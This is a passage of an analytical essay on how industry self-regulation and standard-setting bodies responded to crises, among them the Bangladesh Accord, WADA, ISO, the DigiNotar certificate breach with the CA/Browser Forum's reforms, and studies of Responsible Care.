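Until then, each Western brand had usually checked its own suppliers, which gave it little influence over them. For example, a factory might earn $40,000 a year from each of ten brands and need $200,000 of repairs. If one brand threatened to leave, the owner could refuse to make them, since the lost income would take five years to exceed the cost of the repairs. If all ten threatened to leave, it would take six months. A brand that acted alone would also have to find another supplier, while its competitors kept buying from the unsafe factory.

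Unions and campaign groups had proposed a joint agreement after a fatal factory fire in 2012, but only two brands signed, and it never took effect. The Rana Plaza collapse led many more to sign. Over 220 brands and retailers and two global union federations eventually joined the five-year Bangladesh Accord, according to Ashwin, Kabeer and Schüßler (2020). The separate Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety was much smaller and consisted mainly of American brands.

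Brands and unions had three seats each on the Accord's steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair. The Accord employed its own engineers to inspect factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and it published the repair plans. If a factory refused to make the repairs, every member brand had to stop buying from it. The brands each paid up to $500,000 a year for the inspections and had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs.

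The unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke these promises, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the agreement. In 2016 the unions brought two cases in The Hague against brands whose names remained secret. Both cases settled. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

The Accord's engineers found more than 80,000 hazards when they first inspected about 1,100 factories. In 17 factories the danger was so severe that they recommended immediate evacuation. By the time the first agreement expired in 2018, factories had on average completed more than 84% of the repairs they needed, and by December 2020 they had completed 93%.

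These figures are better evidence of changed conduct than a count of certificates, because an engineer can check whether the owner has installed a fire door. They do not measure how many deaths the repairs prevented, and a single outstanding repair may matter more than dozens of finished ones. The Accord also did little about other problems in the industry, such as low wages.

### Why the Accord lost control in Bangladesh

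Factory owners had no seat on the steering committee, although they had to pay for most of the repairs. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, estimated the cost at about $403 million in total and between $120,000 and $320,000 for most factories. Owners complained in interviews that the brands demanding safer buildings were also pressing them for lower prices. The government objected to a foreign agreement regulating factories on its territory and worried about an industry that produced about 80% of the country's exports.

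An owner whom the Alliance had excluded brought the decisive challenge. The Accord recognised the Alliance's decisions, so he lost access to the brands in both groups. He made some repairs, but the Accord still considered his buildings unsafe. A national body with less strict requirements then approved the buildings, and he went to court.

The Supreme Court of Bangladesh used the case to examine whether the Accord could operate in the country at all. It accepted that the Accord had been justified in the emergency of 2013, but held that the emergency was over. It also ruled that the Accord could not call a factory unsafe if the national programme considered it safe. The Accord had 281 days to close its operations.

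The Accord then negotiated a handover to a local body whose board includes factory owners, brands and unions. The owners' association was to run the new body's daily work. The Accord's operations in Bangladesh ended in 2020, although The Loop's *What can we make of transnational industrial democracy* dates the handover to 2021.

The brands and unions had never meant the Accord to be permanent. When the first agreement expired in 2018, they signed a transitional one that was to last two or three years, until a Bangladeshi institution was ready to take over. The court therefore changed the timing and terms of a handover they already expected. They lost their exclusive control to the factory owners, whose factories the Accord had inspected.

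The Accord's brands had power over factories because they could withdraw their orders, but they had no public authority behind them in Bangladesh. API's Center for Offshore Safety had few members and no such commercial power, but American law required operators to use the auditors it accredited.

### Anti-doping after the Russian scandal

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) created the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999, under pressure from governments after a doping scandal in cycling. The IOC is a private organisation in Switzerland that owns and runs the Olympic Games. The IOC and the governments each pay half of WADA's budget and appoint equal numbers of board members. In practice, the IOC's appointees have had more influence because they act together more easily.

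WADA writes the World Anti-Doping Code and monitors whether other organisations follow it. National agencies arrange the tests, and laboratories analyse the samples. Before the scandal, sports federations decided how to punish athletes, even though a long ban for a star could harm their own competitions.

In late 2014, two Russian whistleblowers described a state-run doping scheme on German television. Well before the broadcast, they had sent WADA many reports, which it passed to the international athletics federation. Investigators later found that people in that federation had ignored or covered up signs of doping.

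WADA commissioned two investigations, though a leaked memo showed that its president had first told staff to watch the public reaction. The investigators concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in or benefited from the doping scheme. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, state agents had swapped athletes' samples for clean ones inside the testing laboratory.

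Between 2015 and 2020, WADA gained much more control over the organisations that apply its code. It set stricter standards for laboratories, sent inspectors to national agencies and made them complete an annual questionnaire. It introduced a scale of penalties, which left federations less room to protect their athletes. With the IOC, it set up the Independent Testing Authority to run tests for federations and event organisers. Some national agencies complained that WADA's inspectors applied the same approach everywhere and ignored local conditions.

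WADA also opened itself to more scrutiny by publishing annual compliance reports, bringing in outside auditors and creating a unit for whistleblowers. But it moved decisions about which organisations had broken the code to its executive committee, which met in private and often published its edited minutes months late.

The IOC changed less. Before the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, it let each sports federation decide whether Russians could compete. The athletics federation excluded the whole Russian team, but others did not. After strong criticism, the IOC banned Russia's team from the 2018 Winter Olympics but allowed individual Russians to compete under a neutral flag. It agreed that WADA should have an independent president and vice-president, but kept its other powers over appointments and its share of WADA's funding. Nobody at the IOC or WADA resigned over the failure.

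The old structure made this outcome likely. Neither the Olympic Charter nor WADA's code specified who the two organisations answered to, what counted as failure or what should happen if they failed. Athletes and sponsors also had no alternative, because nobody could create a rival to the Olympics. This is an extreme version of the lock-in that Awrey describes in financial markets. The IOC could therefore refuse to share power with few consequences, while WADA could impose reforms on laboratories and national agencies without giving up any of its own power.

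Public pressure still had some effect. WADA published the investigators' reports and accepted outside audits though no rule forced it to, and the reports made it harder for the IOC to dismiss the allegations.

Test results can't show whether these reforms reduced doping. About 1.6% of the 300,000 tests in 2016 produced an adverse finding, while an anonymous survey suggested about 30% of athletes at world championships doped. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests testers missed most offenders.

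In a simple example, 300 of 1,000 athletes dope, and a test catches one doper in 20. Testing everyone once gives 15 positive results, or 1.5%. If reforms double the chance of catching a doper to one in ten, and half of the dopers stop as a result, 150 dopers remain. Testing everyone again still gives 15 positive results, so the published figure is the same even though doping has halved.

### Who gained power, and what nobody measured

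| Organisation | Who decided before the crisis | Who decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| API | API wrote RP 75, and companies chose whether to follow it | API writes the text, BSEE chooses the binding edition, and API's Center accredits the auditors |
| Bangladesh Accord | Each brand checked its own suppliers | Brands and unions decided together, then had to share control with factory owners |
| WADA | The IOC and governments controlled WADA, which supervised testing weakly | The IOC and governments still control WADA, which supervises testing more closely |

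The crises had different effects on how private bodies and governments shared power. A government gave API a monitoring role and also made API's standard compulsory. In Bangladesh, brands and unions took on work that the state had neglected, until the country's highest court stopped them. The IOC and the governments on WADA's board shared control before and after the scandal, so the main change was in how firmly WADA could treat the organisations below it.

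The Accord has the clearest evidence of changed conduct, and it gave half its votes to unions representing the workers it was meant to protect. The Center's board had no workers' representatives. WADA and the IOC gave athletes more seats after the scandal, but many athletes felt they still had little influence. Three cases are too few to show that the unions' votes caused the change in Bangladesh, and the brands' combined buying power might have been enough on its own.

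The inquiries were much better at finding out what went wrong than at showing whether the reforms worked. Major disasters are too rare to settle that second question quickly. If a blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon happens on average once in 30 years, the chance of going 15 years without one is 61% if the reforms achieve nothing and only 78% if they halve the risk.

Smaller accidents happen often enough to be more informative. BSEE reports that injury and incident rates have generally fallen since 2010, but safer equipment or a change in the kind of drilling could also explain the decline. A better test would be whether companies that corrected their audit deficiencies later had fewer accidents than companies that did not. BSEE said in 2017 that it would look for such a link, but it had published no results by early 2021, even though operators must send it both their audit reports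 and their annual safety figures.

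## Interviews and technical records from engineering and internet standard-setters

Engineering standard-setters rarely face a crisis as visible as an oil spill. More often, members gradually leave, a rival works faster or a government demands more influence, and researchers have to ask officials what happened. The certificate system for secure websites is better documented because a 2011 break-in at a Dutch company led to a public investigation, and browser makers discussed their response publicly.

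### ISO according to its officials

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards on subjects from freight containers to environmental management, and had produced 22,913 by 2020. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and each has one vote. ISO standards are not legally binding in themselves, but governments often cite them in law.

*The International Organization for Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023), a study by Bijlmakers, draws on official documents and eleven interviews with current and former ISO officials. Most of the crises it describes are pressures that lasted for years.

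| Pressure | ISO's response |
|---|---|
| From the 1950s, newly independent countries wanted standards that suited their needs | A committee on developing countries in 1961, and later cheaper forms of membership |
| In the 1980s, industry groups wrote technology standards faster | Deadlines for committees and the cancellation of old projects |
| After 1985, European members moved staff and money to European standards, which the EU had begun to rely on | A 1991 agreement to develop standards jointly with CEN, the European standards body |
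| A 1994 world trade agreement told governments to use international standards but did not name ISO | Procedures that match the principles of the World Trade Organization |

One official recalled that ISO had about 7,300 projects under way in 1996, three of them 30 years old. The official found "absolutely, in my opinion, no management of the technical program". In 1986, ISO had created a board to manage this work, but the board did not meet until 1994. It then cancelled projects that were at least ten years old unless their committees had a plan to produce a draft within a year.

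ISO also turned down several demands. The United States argued that the EU should have a single representative instead of a vote for each member country, but ISO kept one vote per country. Critics wanted free access to standards that affect the public, but ISO still sells most standards. ISO let experts from six groups of interested parties take part directly in developing ISO 26000, its guide to social responsibility. Campaigners called this a major improvement, but ISO has not repeated it.

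Bijlmakers counts both the changes and the refusals as signs of resilience, so it is hard to say what would have counted as evidence against resilience. Cafaggi would call some of the refusals resistance. Bijlmakers also accepts that ISO's survival was never truly at stake. One official told her, "ISO has not had a significant institutional crisis, I'm happy to say". The study therefore shows how ISO kept its role under pressure, but offers little evidence of how such a body survives a threat to its existence.

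People who have spent their careers at ISO have reason to remember its problems as ones it solved. The study's independence is also limited, because Delimatsis, whose theory it tests, commented on it and co-edited the book in which it appeared. Interviews are most convincing when officials admit something unflattering, as with the unmanaged projects, or when someone else can check the claim. Since 1993, ISO has used standard codes to record the stage of every project, so a researcher could measure whether committees became faster.

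Even that measurement could be misleading. If a committee has eight projects that are three years old and two that are 20 years old, their average age is 6.4 years. Cancelling the two old projects lowers the average to three years, even though the committee isn't writing standards any faster.

### Huawei and the choice of chairs

Telecommunications bodies came under pressure from rivalry between governments as well as companies. Baron and Kanevskaia examined four bodies as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei became more prominent in them (*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, in Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, *Resilience in Technical Standardization*, 2023). One of the four, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is a United Nations agency. The other three are private. 3GPP writes standards for mobile networks, the IEEE for Wi-Fi, and the Internet Engineering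 Task Force (IETF) for internet protocols.

American officials feared that Huawei's employees would use leadership posts to favour the company's technology. The rules for choosing chairs matter because a working group's chair decides when members have reached consensus and can sometimes delay a discussion.

| Body | Who chooses the chairs | Limits on their power |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | An assembly of members | Two terms at most, with attention to regional balance |
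| 3GPP | The working group, by secret ballot every two years | Chair and vice-chair must come from different regions and companies if other candidates exist |
| IEEE | A standards committee or the working group itself | Chairs must stay objective, but there is no general limit on terms |
| IETF | Area directors, whom a committee of randomly drawn volunteers selects | Participants can appeal against a chair's decisions |

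In a 3GPP working group with 100 voters, 30 can request a vote to dismiss the chair, but 71 must support the dismissal. A determined group of 30 can therefore keep the chair in office.

Baron and Kanevskaia found that Huawei had recently sent more people to meetings of 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group than any other organisation. Like other large companies, it also held a disproportionate number of chairs. But Western participants were still a clear majority at all three bodies, and Chinese participants made up a smaller share of chairs than of attendees. This fits the view in LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) that people assert the risks of Chinese influence more often than they demonstrate them. However, the number of chairs is an incomplete measure of influence, since one chair in an important group may have more influence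 than ten elsewhere. Huawei was also hiring experienced participants, and experience is the best predictor of who becomes a chair.

The American response also disrupted these bodies. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on a list that restricts the exchange of technical information with it. For a short time that year, 3GPP's chairs had to open meetings by reading a statement on American export rules. The IEEE also issued a statement about the restrictions. Members objected, and both organisations withdrew or reversed their positions. Excluding Huawei would have meant abandoning the principle that anyone may take part, which is one of the main reasons companies accept the standards.

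None of the four bodies closed or lost its main work during the period studied. The 2019 reversals suggest that members would rather tolerate Huawei's presence than split the standards. Baron and Kanevskaia think all four bodies depend on chairs who set aside their employers' interests, which is hard to verify. They do not conclude that any of the four has the safest rules.

### How attackers impersonated Google

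When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that the server belongs to the bank. The server presents a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The company that issues it, called a certificate authority, is supposed to confirm that the applicant controls the site before signing the certificate. The browser accepts the signature if the authority is on a list of trusted issuers that comes with the software.

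In 2011 any certificate authority on a browser's trusted list could vouch for almost any website. A bank that bought its certificate from a careful authority was still at risk from a careless one, because browsers would usually accept a false certificate for the bank's site from any authority on the list.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all.

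DigiNotar discovered some of the fraudulent certificates on 19 July, when its staff repaired a routine check that had stopped working. It revoked the ones it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of the month, its employees believed they had contained the problem.

They had missed a certificate for Google. Attackers redirected people in Iran from Google to a fake server, probably by corrupting the system that turns website names into network addresses. The server presented DigiNotar's certificate, so most browsers would not have warned the user. The attackers may have read messages and collected passwords. The records show 298,140 affected network addresses, about 95% of them in Iran, but this is only a rough guide to the number of people.

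Google's Chrome browser ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites. A Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a support forum on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar found the first false certificates.

### Why browser makers removed the company

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar from its trusted list within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the breach, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own website for browser extensions.

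Removing DigiNotar from a browser's list of trusted authorities was not enough, because the browser could still accept DigiNotar's certificates if another authority had vouched for them. Mozilla therefore marked the certificates as explicitly untrusted on 6 September (Mozilla, 2011). Microsoft issued a similar update the following week (Frantzen, 2011, *More DigiNotar intermediate certificates blocklisted at Microsoft*).

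The Dutch government had asked Mozilla to exempt the certificates that DigiNotar issued for public services, and Mozilla agreed. After an audit, the government withdrew its assurance that these certificates were safe, and Mozilla ended the exemption. The Dutch telecommunications regulator cancelled DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of electronic signatures on 14 September. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's post.

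Another certificate authority, Comodo, had been breached in March 2011, and a signature left on DigiNotar's servers matched one from that attack. Mozilla did not remove Comodo, because Comodo had detected the false certificates, contained them and reported them immediately. One reader of Mozilla's post argued that punishing a company for a mistake it had reported would teach other companies to hide theirs.

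Other readers suspected that Comodo was too large to remove. DigiNotar was both smaller and less open, so two cases cannot show which difference mattered more. If issuers believed that size mattered more, they would have learned little from the episode about prompt reporting.

### How a voluntary standard became a condition of business

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted its Baseline Requirements on 22 November 2011, to take effect on 1 July 2012. The requirements include rules on how an authority checks an applicant's identity, protects its systems and revokes certificates. SC Media reported that more than 50 organisations had worked on the text for several years, so the requirements probably did not begin as a reaction to the DigiNotar breach, despite the timing. The breach may have made them easier to adopt.

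CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (2011) made clear that the Forum could not impose the requirements itself. They would bind certificate authorities only if software makers adopted and enforced them. According to SecurityWeek, the Forum asked browser and operating system makers to adopt and enforce them when deciding which authorities to include. Wilson (2025) recounts in *Discussion Period Begins* that they later did, and that the requirements became the basic threshold for inclusion.

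In an invented example, an issuer earns €2 million a year from certificates and would have to spend €300,000 a year to meet the standard. Its customers cannot see how well it protects its servers, so they will not pay extra for better protection. Even a certain fine of €100,000 would not persuade it to comply, because paying the fine would be cheaper. But if browser makers remove issuers that break the rules, it could lose the whole €2 million, and complying is cheaper once the chance of removal exceeds 15%.

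A browser maker's threat to remove an issuer also has to be credible. Removing an issuer that supplies one website in 1,000 would disrupt few sites, but suddenly removing one that supplies one in five would trigger warnings on all of those sites, and many users would blame the browser. The browser maker can avoid this by rejecting only certificates issued after a certain date, which gives websites time to find another supplier.

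Browser makers have withdrawn trust from issuers much larger than DigiNotar, including Symantec and Entrust. Membership of the Forum does not protect an issuer, because each browser maker decides for itself which issuers to trust. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC083v3* (2025) shows that Entrust was still voting there in January 2025.

Unlike the clothing brands in Bangladesh, a large browser maker can act alone. An online shop cannot let every visitor who uses one popular browser see a security warning, so it needs a certificate that all the main browsers accept. When browser makers set a common date, they also solve the coordination problem that keeps users on an old standard.

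### Shorter lifetimes for certificates

A certificate expires after a fixed period, and the website then needs a new one. A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use the certificate's cryptographic key if it is stolen, and it makes issuers check more often who controls the site.

Wilson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, set out a plan to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. According to Encryption Consulting, Apple proposed it. Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*, reported that 25 of the 30 participating issuers voted in favour and none against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported the plan. The change entered the Forum's rules on 16 May 2025, with limits that tighten in stages.

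| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Minimum certificates needed to cover 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 3 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 5 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 10 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 22 |

The dates come from *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). By 2029, once an issuer has checked that an applicant controls a site, it will also be able to reuse that check for other certificates for at most 10 days, instead of 398. Few organisations will want to do this by hand. In November 2025 the Forum also shortened the lifetimes of certificates that identify software publishers, with seven of nine issuers in favour, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025).

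The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained from the April 2025 vote. In a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it called the last reduction, from 100 days to 47, "too drastic". It feared that websites unable to automate their renewals might give up encryption. Users of those sites would then be less safe, although the rule was meant to protect them.

Shorter certificate lifetimes would not have prevented the DigiNotar attack. A 47-day certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have expired on 26 August, only two days before the public warning, and an intruder who controlled the servers could have issued another.

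Shorter certificate lifetimes make browser makers' deadlines harder to evade. Supporters of a 2019 proposal to shorten lifetimes complained that some certificate authorities had "backdated" certificates to get around new rules, according to the CA/Browser Forum (2019). If browsers reject certificates that an authority creates after 28 February, the authority could create one in June and backdate it to 28 February. A certificate with a 398-day lifetime would then work until the following spring, but one with a 47-day lifetime would have expired on 16 April, before the authority created it.

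Shorter certificate lifetimes also let a browser maker phase out an unreliable issuer faster. Once browsers reject the issuer's new certificates, its old ones expire within 47 days instead of 13 months. This leaves fewer websites exposed and gives issuers more reason to fear the browser makers.

### Have browser makers simply taken over?

Ken Dawber, a reader of Mozilla's 2011 post, objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". He wanted outsiders to judge DigiNotar and a competent company to run its service in the meantime. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that a temporary manager could not recall the false certificates already in use. He added that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

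Veditz was right about the emergency. His point about choice is weaker, because website owners cannot choose their visitors' browsers. When no attack is under way, a phased removal leaves time for an outside panel to review the decision, so there is no need to deny a hearing.

Issuers have formal power in the CA/Browser Forum because a ballot needs two-thirds of their votes. If 30 issuers vote, 11 can block a proposal. In July 2026, 19 issuers and only two browser makers, Apple and Mozilla, voted on one change, according to the Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026).

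A browser maker can set a stricter rule without the CA/Browser Forum. The 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes began when Apple announced that its products would reject new certificates with longer lifetimes. The Forum then wrote the limit into its requirements. In September 2026 the Forum added a provision to its rules for email certificates, copying it from the policy of a database that browser makers run.

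The 2025 vote is therefore hard to interpret. Twenty-five issuers may have thought shorter lifetimes were a good idea. Some may also have expected Apple to impose the change anyway and seen no benefit in opposing a company that could remove them. TWCA's decision to abstain despite its objection fits the second explanation but does not prove it. Helme points out in *shorter certificates are coming* that the votes are public, but they do not show how each issuer would have voted without the threat.

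The objection is largely correct that browser makers decide whether the rules have any effect, although the Forum still drafts them and its members can improve or delay a proposal. This still differs from hollowing out, because the rules have become stricter and an issuer that ignores them can lose its business.

Browser makers have reason to use their power to protect their users, but website owners bear much of the burden of extra certificate renewals and have no voting category in the CA/Browser Forum. After 2011 the Forum announced a reform to become a more "multi-stakeholder forum", but its ballots in 2026 still counted only the votes of issuers and software makers.

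### Slow pressure, sudden failure and the records they leave

ISO's management board took eight years to hold its first meeting, while browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the public warning. Pressure on ISO came slowly, so it could choose which demands to meet. The DigiNotar breach left browser makers little time to weigh alternatives, but it also made clear exactly what had gone wrong.

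The comparison is imperfect because the breach hit a company that issued certificates, whereas ISO, a standard-setter, came under pressure itself. Nobody tried to close the CA/Browser Forum. Slow pressure may be more dangerous to a standard-setter, since members and governments can take their work elsewhere one project at a time, leaving no single failure for an inquiry to examine. In 2022 the European Commission caused a controversy when it commissioned a standard for radio equipment. According to Ruhlig (2023), in *Technical Standardization and Innovation in a Changing Geopolitical Landscape*, people would previously have expected the work to go to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

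Interviews explain motives better than technical records do. An ISO official recalled that the American proposal on EU representation failed because members saw the individual European countries as an asset, which a list of votes could not have shown. But interviewees may wrongly believe that a crisis is over. DigiNotar's staff would probably have told an interviewer in early August 2011 that the company had dealt with its crisis, when attackers were about to use its certificate against people in Iran.

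Technical records can mislead too. DigiNotar stored its certificate servers' logs on machines the intruder controlled. The intruder had altered some of the logs, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not treat a clean log as evidence that nothing had happened. They learned more about the attack from the requests that victims' browsers had sent to check whether the Google certificate was still valid.

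Researchers could similarly check ISO's account of its recovery from the European crisis against outside evidence. The budgets and staffing records of the German, French, British and Italian standards bodies would show how much work they took away from ISO after 1985 and whether they brought it back after the agreement with CEN.

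## Measured effects of safety programmes formed after accidents

Some of the best statistical evidence on whether a surviving safety programme improves safety comes from Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme. Only some chemical companies belonged, but most sizeable plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners were members, so researchers could compare the two groups over many years.

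### Codes without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

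The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to take part. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop date the programme's first version to the mid-1980s and report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of it by 2000.

The American programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum amount, so a company could have met it by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association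 could expel members that ignored the codes, but it never did.

Supporters thought the programme could work without penalties because executives of lagging companies would be embarrassed in front of their peers, engineers would share what they knew, and managers would gradually come to care more about safety. Sceptics expected companies to join for the reputation and skip the expensive parts.

A survey by campaigners gave the sceptics some early support. The codes required members to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about these policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

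### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and recorded how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, and they polluted more than similar companies. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement.

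When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, the gap was no longer significant. This method removes lasting differences between companies, but it relies only on those that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not improved them.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led regulators and campaigners to scrutinise non-members more closely. If so, it helped to clean up the industry, and comparing members with non-members would wrongly suggest that it failed.

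### Which companies join

A programme that attracts dirty or dangerous plants can look useless even if it works. For example, 100 hazardous plants might each have a 4% chance of a serious accident in a given year, while 100 safer plants each have a 1% chance.

| Plants that join | Effect of the programme | Accidents per 100 members | Accidents per 100 non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hazardous, 20 safer | Halves accidents | 1.7 | 1.6 |
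| 20 hazardous, 80 safer | None | 1.6 | 3.4 |

In the first row, the programme halves the risk at every plant that joins, but members still have slightly more accidents than non-members. In the second row, members look more than twice as safe as non-members even though the programme has no effect.

A researcher who knew how hazardous each plant was could compare members with equally hazardous non-members, but companies know more about their own dangers than outsiders do. Economists therefore look for an "instrument", something that pushes some companies to join and has no other effect on safety. Suppose the association had invited 1,000 plants chosen at random, but not another 1,000. If 600 of the invited plants and 200 of the others joined, the invitations would have added 400 members. If the invited group then had 30 accidents and the other group had 38, membership would appear to have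 prevented eight accidents among those 400 plants, or two per 100.

That answer assumes the letter affected accidents only through its effect on membership. If the letter also reminded managers to check their valves, and the reminder alone prevented four accidents, the true benefit of membership would be one accident prevented per 100 plants.

Companies did not join Responsible Care at random, so researchers had to find factors that affected membership but did not directly affect pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. For companies with several plants, it used the characteristics of a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring in its Louisiana plant. The pressure in New Jersey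 should not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions, unless Dow develops cleaner equipment for one plant and installs it at both. For the full sample, the paper used whether a company had belonged to the industry association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with a similar plant outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

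The direction of the published estimate, a 15.1% rise in pollution intensity, is more reliable than its exact size. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee. Its plausible range ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so the published estimate falls outside it. Neither version found that members had reduced their pollution on average.

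### Fewer accidents, perhaps

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. They followed 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital.

In the raw figures, members had an accident in 1.59% of plant-years (one plant observed for one year), compared with 1.12% for non-members. After correcting for selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme had prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. For accidents that involved leaks, fires or explosions, or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes, the estimated reduction was 86%. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

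The instrument was the share of a company's emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law already required plants to control. A company that had to cut these anyway would find the pollution code cheaper to follow, so it would have more reason to join. Equipment that burns or absorbs fumes at the chimney should not prevent workplace accidents such as falls from ladders.

The argument is reasonable, but the link between the instrument and membership is less obvious than it sounds. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) used the same instrument in a later study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, but expected the opposite effect because they thought companies already paying to control hazardous pollutants would be less willing to take on a voluntary programme.

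The 69% reduction also depends on the model's estimate that, without the programme, members would have had accidents in 4.31% of plant-years, nearly four times the actual rate for non-members. Some difference is plausible, because members owned bigger plants in dirtier branches of the industry. A different method, which compared members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The main result was also significant only at the 10% level, meaning that a result at least as strong could occur about one time in ten even if the programme had no effect.

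Responsible Care may still have reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that preventing accidents is often cheap and pays for itself. Managers can do a lot by paying attention, workers want to avoid injury, and a safer plant has lower insurance and legal costs. Reducing emissions often requires a company to rebuild part of its production process, and the company may gain nothing if the law does not restrict the chemical. A programme that relies on executives' attention should therefore be better at reducing accidents than emissions.

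Reporting may also explain part of the gap. Plants estimate their own emissions, but they cannot easily overlook a death. King and Lenox note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. If joining made a company report more carefully, its reported pollution could rise even if its real pollution did not. The two studies also used different instruments, which may account for some of the gap.

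### After outside certification

Academic criticism seems to have helped change Responsible Care. When The Duke Chronicle reported Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

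In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers of how companies ran the programme, but the reviewers did not audit the companies or look for breaches of regulations. In June 2002 the association approved certification by outside auditors. From 2005 members had to obtain this certification, with a first round to be completed by the end of 2007 and renewal every three years.

Critics had wanted third-party certification, and two studies looked for its effects by comparing the change among members after 2005 with the change among non-members over the same period. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and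 Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible average effect on emissions.

The accident result is weaker evidence than it seems, because serious accidents are rare. Even in the larger sample used in the 2014 draft of that study, members had only about 55 accidents in 16 years. At that rate, they would have had about 21 between 2005 and 2010. If certification had prevented a quarter of those, the total would have fallen by about five, but such a count commonly varies by four or five through chance alone. The pollution result is harder to dismiss, because every plant in the study reported emissions, so the measure did not depend on rare events.

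Li and colleagues also reported in the draft that membership itself had no significant effect on accidents between 1995 and 2010, unlike in the earlier period. They suggested that the benefit may have gone mainly to early members, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. By 2002 the association recognised that regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements.

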